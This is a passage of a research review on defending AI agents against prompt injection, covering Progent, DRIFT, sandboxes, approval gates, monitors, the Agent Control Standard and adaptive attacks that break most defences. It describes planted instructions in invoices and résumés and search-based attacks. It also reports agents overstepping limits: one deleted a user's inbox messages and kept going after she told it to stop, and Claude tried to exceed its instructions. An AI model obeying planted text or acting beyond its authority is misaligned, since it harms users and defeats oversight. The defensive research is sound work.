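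A language model drafts the rules from the user's request before the agent has read any outside text, so that people don't have to write new ones for each request. The model can propose changes as the agent gathers more information. It first decides whether the latest tool call could justify a change, without seeing what the call returned. It reads the result and drafts new rules only if it decides that the call could.

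A solver, which is software that settles logical questions by proof, then compares the old and new rules. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow, the new rules $P'$ take effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

This means the new rules allow nothing the old ones did not. Any other change needs approval. Suppose the first draft of the rules allows payments of up to 500 euros to any account. Once the agent has looked up Acme's saved account number, the model proposes the rule shown above, which applies at once because it is narrower. If planted text led the model to add permission to forward the user's email, the solver would detect that the change widens the rules and hold it for approval.

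In its designers' own tests with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, a second set of simulated tasks in ten scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules reduced the rate there to 0%.

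In these tests, Shi, He and colleagues automatically approved every update that widened the rules, to simulate a careless user. The main figures therefore depend on how well GPT-4o resisted the attacks while drafting rules, and they don't measure how much refusing such updates would protect the agent. When GPT-4o drafted the rules once and never changed them, 2.5% of attacks in AgentDojo succeeded. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first draft and every update that widened it. Only 6% of updates did so, which left the reviewer with fairly little to read.

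Progent also reduced successful attacks on models that already resisted most of them. With Claude Sonnet 4 running the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. With Meta-SecAlign, the rate fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. Narisetty and colleagues also found a large reduction in a small independent test on a much weaker model.

A company can place Progent between an existing agent and its external tools without changing the agent. Progent can't check the agent's built-in tools from there, so the company would have to add Progent to the agent's code to cover them.

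### DRIFT: a planned sequence of calls

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the order of tool calls as well as their arguments. A language model called the planner reads only the user's request and writes the shortest sequence of calls that should complete it. For the invoice, the sequence might be to find Acme's email, read the attachment and send the payment. The planner also writes a checklist for each call of the values it needs and where they should come from.

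A validator compares every call with the plan and the checklist. If the agent departs from the plan, a language model sorts the new tool into one of three classes. "Read" tools only look things up, "write" tools change data, and "execute" tools deal with third parties, for example by sending email. Read calls go ahead. For the other two classes, the model judges whether the call fits the user's original request. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. Otherwise, it asks the user.

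The invoice assistant could therefore look up Acme's record even if it hadn't planned to. A second payment would go ahead only if the model judged it acceptable. But as with other fixed plans, a false account number would still be accepted if the checklist took the number from the attachment.

DRIFT's third part, the isolator, is a filter much like PromptArmor. Before a tool result enters the agent's memory, the isolator masks any instructions in it that conflict with the user's request.

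Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model.

| Version | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan with validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Full DRIFT | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator alone | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

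The fixed plan stopped most attacks, but the agent failed about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete and did especially badly on those needing three or more calls. Letting a model approve departures from the plan recovered three-quarters of that loss but more than doubled the attack success rate. The full system needed a filter to bring that rate below the fixed plan's. DRIFT thus combines outside limits with model judgement, and it lacks a solver like Progent's to check the model's changes to the plan.

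Li and colleagues also ran Progent with GPT-4o-mini and measured attack success rates of 9.4% on AgentDojo and 15.8% on Agent Security Bench, well above the figures Progent's designers reported. The weaker model may explain the gap, or Li's team may have used an earlier version of Progent. As with the filters, each team's own system did better in that team's tests.

### Short-lived credentials

A permanent credential, such as a password or an access key, works until somebody cancels it, so an agent that holds one puts everything it unlocks at risk for as long as the agent runs. OpenAI recommends giving each task a token that records the user, the agent and the permitted purpose. The agent's software exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that allows one kind of action on one resource. A separate service keeps the permanent credentials out of the model's prompt, so planted text can't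 get the model to reveal them.

The invoice assistant might receive a credential that works only with the bank's payment service and expires after a few minutes. An attacker who stole it the next day could not use it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends such credentials for coding agents, which can leak secrets through logs and other output.

An agent can still make a bad payment while its credential is valid. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent may not cancel a credential it has already obtained, so whoever responds to an incident has to stop the agent and cancel the credential. Companies have long used expiring credentials for ordinary software, and there is little reason to expect them to work differently for agents, but neither document tests this.

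### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox, such as the one around Codex's commands, uses the operating system to restrict which files a program can open or change, which other programs it can start and which network addresses it can contact. Limits on outgoing traffic, or egress, matter most against theft, since stolen data has to leave by some route. Commonly, all traffic goes through a proxy that connects only to approved addresses. If the invoice assistant could contact only the mail server and the bank, an instruction to upload bank statements to an attacker's website would fail. The assistant could still email the statements to the attacker, because it needs email for its work, so email needs its own rule about recipients.

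Whether a coding agent has a sandbox depends on the product and its settings. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, found in July 2026 that Codex's sandbox kept some sensitive folders read-only, even inside a project the agent could otherwise edit. Claude Code offered a sandbox that users had to switch on, and OpenCode had permission rules but no sandbox.

Sandboxes also differ in strength. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares the engines behind them on criteria such as how much of the host computer they expose, their record of security flaws and how quickly their makers fix them. Engineers use similar criteria to judge isolation for ordinary software.

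Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much these limits hinder agents. They gave 12 coding agents 89 command-line tasks, with three trials each, under three levels of access. In the first, the agent had full administrator rights and open access to files and the network. The second removed only the administrator rights. The third also confined network traffic to an approved list and made most of the file system read-only.

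Under the strictest settings, every agent's task completion rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The researchers showed that 82 of the 89 tasks were still possible, so the limits ruled out only seven. Agents that met a restriction tended to keep trying until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. The limits appeared only as ordinary errors, so telling agents about them in advance might prevent some of this wasted effort.

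Much of the loss in completed tasks may come from removing administrator rights. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, completed 71.9% of the tasks with administrator rights, 56.6% without them and 53.9% under the strictest settings, which also limited network and file access. Grok 4.5, running in xAI's own harness, completed 82.0%, 73.0% and 74.9%. With so few trials the small differences mean little, but the network and file limits caused hardly any further failures for these two agents. Grok's costs kept rising as the settings tightened.

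Davidovich and colleagues did not attack the agents, so their experiment measured the drawbacks of the restrictions but not how much harm they prevent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that nobody has tested runtime policy checks in software repositories either. Repositories are a hard case because their documentation often contains commands that the agent is supposed to run.

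### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to judge a whole design. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

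Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs to read untrusted text, access something valuable and act on it should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta reasons that the worst injections depend on all three, so removing any one blocks them. The rule draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

The invoice assistant has all three properties. It needs B, because it can't pay without access to a bank account. One way to satisfy the rule is to keep A and B and restrict C, which is how Meta treats an email agent that writes only to trusted recipients. The assistant would read invoices from anyone but need approval to pay a supplier that isn't already saved, so the planted payment would fail. It might still overpay Acme or pay the wrong saved supplier, and somebody has to approve each new supplier.

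Alternatively, the company could keep B and C and restrict A. The assistant would read only email from authenticated, known suppliers, but could pay any account. This would block a stranger's invoice, but a criminal who took over Acme's mailbox could have money sent to any account. ROPE's trust in named senders has the same weakness to a mailbox takeover.

Both designs comply with the rule, but an attacker could gain much less from the first. The rule counts properties and doesn't measure how thoroughly a design has removed one, so a team still has to work out what each restriction would stop.

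An agent's properties may also change during a session. Meta's example is an agent that starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently disables outside communication before it opens internal systems. The change has to be permanent because hostile text from earlier in the session may still be in the prompt.

Meta supports the rule with hypothetical examples but reports no experiments. It says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if the user approves requests without reading them.

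### When the work needs broad rights

One objection to such limits is that people want agents because agents can work out for themselves how to do a task, and nobody can list the necessary permissions in advance. OpenAI accepts that controls that obstruct legitimate work may push employees towards less supervised tools. It suggests starting with a narrow purpose and widening the agent's access as more evidence shows that the limits work.

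Defenders of least privilege can reply that an agent may need many permissions over a month but few at any moment. An assistant that pays invoices on Monday and books flights on Tuesday needs both permissions, but not at the same time. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* makes a similar point about a coding agent, which can fix a failing test without permission to change the pipeline that builds and releases the software. When several agents share a task, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) argues that each should have its own permissions, which a single policy for the whole task can't provide.

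The reply is weaker for recurring and open-ended work. The Frontier Model Forum lists permissions that are granted when needed and revoked afterwards as an open research problem, and notes that they are poorly suited to jobs such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. Li and colleagues found that every defence they tried on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks performed poorly, including Progent and their own.

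### When a model writes the rules

If a model drafts the permissions, they will include any mistakes it makes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on the quality of its rules, and that hostile text in a tool result might lead the system to loosen them. The objection about loosening appears to concern an earlier version, since the solver now holds any such change for approval.

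The first point still holds, because the solver can prove that new rules allow less than the old ones but can't check whether they allow the right thing. If the model narrowed "any account" to the number on a false invoice, the change would take effect automatically. Progent lets a company guard against this with fixed rules that take priority over anything the model drafts, such as one that forbids payments to accounts outside the supplier list, but a person has to write that rule and keep the list correct.

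The choice of model to write the rules also matters, though not enormously. When Shi, He and colleagues tried different models, attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5% with all of them. A vague request is harder to handle, because the user may not have decided what the agent should be allowed to do.

Even correct rules don't stop every attack. Shi, He and colleagues treat attacks that use only the calls a task needs as out of scope, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. Jing and colleagues note that a sequence of calls can be harmful even when each call looks harmless. For example, ten payments of 500 euros all satisfy a rule that caps each payment at 500. OpenAI advises putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means a daily limit at the bank.

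## The case for human approval and supervision while the agent runs

A daily limit at the bank caps what the invoice assistant can lose, but the assistant can still pay a bill that the company doesn't want paid. The company may be disputing the work or waiting for a delivery, and perhaps only one person knows. No technical measure can determine what an organisation wants done, so on this view people have to authorise an agent's important actions, watch its work and be able to stop it.

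Users also want different things. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would hinder someone who books through a specialist travel service and fail to protect someone who never wants to share the details. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, argue that software can enforce a rule at runtime only if it can observe the event, decide whether the rule applies and step in soon enough. They leave to people the rules that depend on contested values or context.

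Even *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper on label-based defences, accepts that they can replace human approval only for security. The defences don't catch an agent that misunderstands its task, and some approvals exist for legal or ethical reasons.

The approval step has to be enforced by software that the agent can't skip, because an agent may ignore an instruction to check with its user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

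### How an approval gate works

An approval gate holds a tool call until a person approves or rejects it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The designer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. For example, the rules might let the invoice assistant read email, block it from closing an account, and require approval before it pays a new supplier.

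Products differ in which actions need human approval. GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, runs read-only tool calls without asking but requests the user's approval for others. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most relied on frequent approval prompts, an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect, or both. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions for that browser.

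A gate also needs a procedure for what happens after it refuses an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent, in a mode where a classifier approves or refuses actions in the user's place. The software tells the agent why the action was refused and instructs it to look for a safer route without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the process. Without such a limit, a hijacked agent could keep trying variations until one got through.

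Approval should cover only the exact call the person reviewed. If the finance manager approves a payment of 400 euros to Acme and the account number then changes, the payment should need new approval.

### How carefully people check

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On its own, that figure is weak evidence of careless review, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans contain more to disagree with.

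Anthropic also ran an experiment that separates careless approval from justified approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

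The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer on a live system. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making automatic review the default. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because they stayed the same throughout.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, so the user isn't asked to approve actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent had blanket approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action (some reports involved both). Such reports can't show how often prompts prevented damage, because they only cover cases where an agent mishandled files. In *Let the Agent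 Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners watched an agent more or less closely depending on the apparent risk, their trust in it, and how rushed or tired they were.

People are also poor at noticing when an attacker has taken over their agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants realistic tasks to do with an agent's help. In one, participants chose a job candidate while a hidden note in a résumé manipulated the agent. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, though 75.3% had been confident that they could recognise AI risks. Technical experts were often more susceptible than others. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and made checking easy. The experiment covered more than approval prompts, but users who don't suspect an attack have little reason to refuse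 an action the agent asks them to approve.

Yan's results are more encouraging. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, or about 68% excluding the most innocuous, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. All seven would have gone ahead without an approval requirement, so this is evidence that approval prevents unwanted actions, at least in a simulation without an attacker.

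The sessions were short, and every prompt said in plain language what the assistant would do, including any recipient or amount. Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command in the middle of other work. These differences could explain much of the gap between the two results.

### Standing rules and automatic reviewers

If people tire of approval prompts, they could make some decisions in advance. Yan had a second group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on every action.

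Yan recruited some of the second group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Still, participants reported a strong sense of control whichever system they used, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a gate works.

In a third group, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9%. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten therefore didn't make people noticeably stricter, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

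In Anthropic's auto mode, fixed rules let most actions through, and a classifier decides on the rest in the user's place. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so text planted in a web page does not reach it directly, even if that text misleads the agent.

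Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in actual use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Few studies of agents measure harm outside a test. But the comparison can't establish that automatic review caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because a model graded the harm. It also doesn't compare manual approval with no approval.

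The classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to exceed its instructions, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Advocates of human approval say only the user can decide this kind of question, and some of the 52 cases came to light because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably worse for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

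### Showing the approver the consequence

A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the approval request omits important context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, and nothing in the file's name suggests a problem. The reviewer could recognise the problem only by connecting the file to an earlier step.

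The proposed approval prompt quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action and the combined effect, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind that statement. Software that records the agent's tool calls supplies all of this information, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own description, which an attacker may have influenced.

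Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in all. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
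| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. It is uncertain whether reorganising that information helped, since the adjusted difference between the last two versions was 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each of these versions had seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

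Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A reviewer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand will probably be less alert. The two most informative prompts also took at least twice as long to answer as the plain one, which would be hard to sustain over hundreds of requests a day.

### Asking for approval less often

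Another way to save a reviewer's attention is to ask for approval only when software can't establish that an action is safe. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (ICLR 2026) measures how much this reduces approval requests. Its baseline agent asks before every consequential tool call. The other agents label data, as FIDES does, and ask only about calls that fail the policy check.

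The paper uses two measures. The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks an agent completes. The other is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no more than $k$ approvals each:

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{number of tasks attempted}}$$

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes five without approval, two with one approval each and one with four, and it fails the other two. Its HITL load is 6, its TCR@0 is 50%, its TCR@1 is 70%, and its completion rate with unlimited approvals is 80%. Papers on label-based defences usually compare the defended agent's TCR@0 with an undefended agent's completion rate, which in effect assumes unlimited approvals for the undefended agent. The defences therefore appear to reduce task completion more than they would in a comparison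 with an agent that has to ask for approval.

These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed (HITL load) | Tasks completed without approval (TCR@0) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the paper's own design, builds on FIDES. It tells the planning model which labels and policies apply, so the model can look for a way to do the task without needing approval. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call that depends on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and avoid ten approval requests. But if the email also contains a planted instruction that the user overlooks, the endorsement makes that instruction trusted too.

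On WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. These tasks were easy to protect because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, and never needed to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

No people took part in these experiments. The researchers ran the tasks without attacks, counted the calls that would have needed approval, and assumed that a person would approve the calls in a successful task and stop any that came from an injection. The study is good evidence that labels can remove unnecessary approval requests, but it doesn't show that people answer the remaining ones any better. Running an experiment like Anthropic's with Prudentia would test that directly.

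### Watching the agent and stopping it

People can supervise an agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to let it work and step in when something looks wrong. This approach suits code that a developer can restore from an earlier version better than it suits payments, where the money may be gone before anyone reacts.

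Stopping an agent properly takes preparation. Somebody has to know the agent is running, have the authority to stop it and be reachable, which is why OWASP's AI Exchange calls for named people to be responsible. They also need a way to stop the agent that doesn't rely on its cooperation, such as ending its process, and they have to cancel its credentials separately. For the invoice assistant, the procedure should also cover payments already waiting at the bank.

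An inventory of agents supports human supervision by recording what each agent is for, who owns it, and which tools and data it can use. If a supplier's email account is compromised, the company can look up which agents read messages from it. The reasoning is sound, but no published study appears to measure whether inventories, named owners or shutdown procedures lead to fewer or smaller harms.

### Agent identity and logs

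An agent that logs in with its user's password looks like the user. If the invoice assistant pays a criminal, the bank's records will show that the finance manager did it. If the assistant had its own identity, the records would show that it acted for the manager, under authority she had delegated for paying invoices. That authority should be narrower than her own, and she should be able to withdraw it without losing her own access.

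Koch and Wellbrock report that NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, begun in 2026, covers identity and authorisation for agents. They find that frameworks from NIST and the standards body ISO set out what an organisation should govern, but not where in a running system to check it. As with inventories, no study seems to have tested whether giving agents separate identities reduces harm. It could plausibly narrow their permissions and make it faster to find out what went wrong.

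The evidence for logs is a little better, but only for logs that software uses while the agent is still working. Logs that people read only after an incident can't prevent it, though they may help shorten later ones. Hossain and colleagues' recorder also feeds a monitor that can block actions without human approval. In simulated attacks on two small open models, the monitor cut the number of runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Without its record of earlier steps, the monitor detected only 20% of the violations that depended on those steps, down from 86%. The monitor also relies on complete records, and its detection rate for these violations fell to 64% when some were missing.

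### The Agent Control Standard

Without a shared standard, companies that run agents from several suppliers would have to build separate gates, logs and inventories for each. The Agent Control Standard (ACS), launched in May 2026, proposes a common format for all three. It now belongs to OWASP's GenAI Security Project, according to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. Microsoft's governance toolkit has a separate module with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification.

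ACS has three parts:

- **Instrument** defines hooks, which are points where the agent's software pauses and describes what is about to happen to a separate program called a Guardian Agent. Hooks cover events such as a user's message, a tool call, a change to memory or the start of a sub-agent.
- **Trace** records these events and decisions in formats that security teams' monitoring tools already accept.
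- **Inspect** produces an "agent bill of materials", an inventory of components such as the agent's models, tools and data sources, and updates it when they change.

Pillar Security, which contributed to version 0.1.0, says the Guardian can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer an action. In the invoice case, a hook would fire before the payment. The Guardian would find that the account wasn't on the supplier list and refer the payment to the finance manager, and the trace would record her answer.

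The standard specifies where a decision takes place and how to express it, but each company still has to write the policy. A Guardian that permitted everything could presumably use the same hooks. ACS also can't ensure that the finance manager reads the prompt.

The standard is not yet fully working. According to the launch announcement, the specification and reference implementations are public, but work on agent identity, short-lived credentials and coding agents is still under way. A copy of the Agent Control Standard (ACS) project's roadmap, which may be out of date, lists definitions first, then working hooks and a sample Guardian in version 1, and software to export the inventory in standard formats in version 2. Support for denying and modifying actions through MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, is not planned until version 3. A buyer should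 therefore ask a supplier to demonstrate a refused tool call, since a product could report events in the ACS format without being able to block them.

The launch announcement gives no test results, and no published study appears to compare harm with and without ACS. Both of the project's named coordinators work for Zenity, which sells security products for agents, though the standard is free to use.

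## Whether tests with fixed attacks predict protection against real attackers

Meta-SecAlign let 1.9% of attacks through on AgentDojo, Progent let 1.0% through, and PromptArmor stopped all of them. These tests all used fixed attacks. Few people dispute the measurements, but they disagree about whether the results predict anything about an attacker who sees one planted text fail and writes another.

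The advantages of fixed tests are mainly practical. They cost little, anyone can repeat them, and buyers can compare the results because every defence faces the same text. They are also a reasonable imitation of mass attacks, in which thousands of companies receive the same text.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that developers should test a defence against people and programs that adapt to its design, instead of against fixed attacks. They cite earlier research on image classifiers, in which defences published at leading conferences regularly failed against variants of simple, known attacks. The public sets of prompt injections are also small, and many developers know those same attacks when they build or train their defences. Narisetty and colleagues extend the criticism to controls outside the model, because the main results for CaMeL, FIDES and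 Progent also come from fixed benchmarks.

### What a perfect score can establish

Even on its own terms, a perfect score leaves room for some attacks to succeed. Suppose a defence faces AgentDojo's original 629 cases and no attack works. If the true success rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{629}$. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

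$$(1-p)^{629} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/629} \approx 0.0048$$

The true rate could therefore be about 0.5%. An assistant that read 1,000 such texts might obey about five of them.

That figure is optimistic because the cases are not independent. AgentDojo reuses its 27 attacker goals across many user tasks, and a tester often uses one attack template for all of them. If every case with the same goal succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 27 trials, and the same formula would put the upper limit on the rate at about 10.5%. The right limit for a real test probably lies between the two.

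Both calculations also assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Running thousands more cases with the same wording would tighten the bound but provide no evidence about other wordings.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 defences and tried to break each one. Ten address prompt injection and two address jailbreaks. They fall into four families:

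- prompts, such as spotlighting and repeating the user's request
- training methods, such as StruQ and Meta-SecAlign
- filters, such as Prompt Guard and PIGuard
- methods that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know, such as DataSentinel

The team also used four families of attack. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose more effective attack text. Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks and rewards it when they work. In search, a language model repeatedly revises its most promising attempts. The fourth family is attacks written by people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team picked the methods it thought most likely to work.

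Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign was about 2% with fixed attacks but 96% in these tests, and StruQ failed in every case tested. PIGuard resisted better than the other filters, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo for two of the models. Model Armor is Google's commercial filter, and MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it makes the same tool calls.

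| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI's filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
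| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns best illustrate how a fixed test can mislead. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on this model, with or without a defence, so a developer who tested any of the seven defences on it could have reported a perfect score. Some of the defences, particularly spotlighting and PIGuard, probably did help, but the fixed test could not have shown which.

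These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. The search program could try up to 800 versions of a text against each case, and when it faced a filter it received the filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues justify this with a long-standing rule in security that a designer should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Successful searches often needed far fewer than 800 tries. The median number before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence.

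People did better than the search program. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors people, because hundreds of them could attempt each scenario and one success was enough. Three participants attempted all 29, and the best of them succeeded in 75%.

Most submissions failed, too. Nasr and colleagues report success rates for submissions against 30 pairings of a model with a defence, and the rate was below 10% in 23 of them. A company that noticed failed attempts and blocked their source would therefore be safer than the headline figures suggest, though text planted on a public web page may have no obvious source to block.

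Earlier studies had also found that attacks often got past defences. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoDojo* that Zhan and colleagues tried four gradient-based attacks on eight defences in 2025 and reached high success rates fairly consistently. Narisetty and colleagues cite another 2025 study, in which Jia and colleagues adapted a gradient-based attack to StruQ and SecAlign. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attack's success against StruQ was between 0.80 and 1.00. Against SecAlign, it was 0.46 on one set of tasks and 0.88 on another.

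SecAlign's designers had run an automated attack on their own models, and it succeeded at most 8% of the time. The models and tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an adaptive test can also be too weak, especially when a defence's designers run it. Ma and colleagues mention a precedent from research on images, a 2020 study that broke 13 defences whose designers had already tested them adaptively.

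### AutoDojo's cheaper attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a well-resourced attacker could break a defence at all. AutoDojo measures what an attacker with fewer resources can do, and other researchers can rerun it. Its attacker is a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which isn't told what defence it faces or what the user will ask. It plants a text, is told only how many times the text worked across several users' requests, and tries again. It gets six rounds for each attacker goal.

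Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo against ten defences on five main models, using 389 cases from AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites. They left out Workspace because agents there often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Utility without an attack | Fixed attack succeeds | AutoDojo succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
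| Reminder not to obey outside text | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI's filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the fixed attacks alone, PIGuard ranked level with CaMeL and ahead of Progent and ROPE. Under AutoDojo, however, attacks on PIGuard succeeded more than three times as often as attacks on Progent, and DataFilter's attack success rate almost tripled. Progent, ROPE and CaMeL held up much better, with rates of at most 7.7% on all five models. The rate for DRIFT, which has a language model judge some of the agent's actions, more than doubled, but from a low base.

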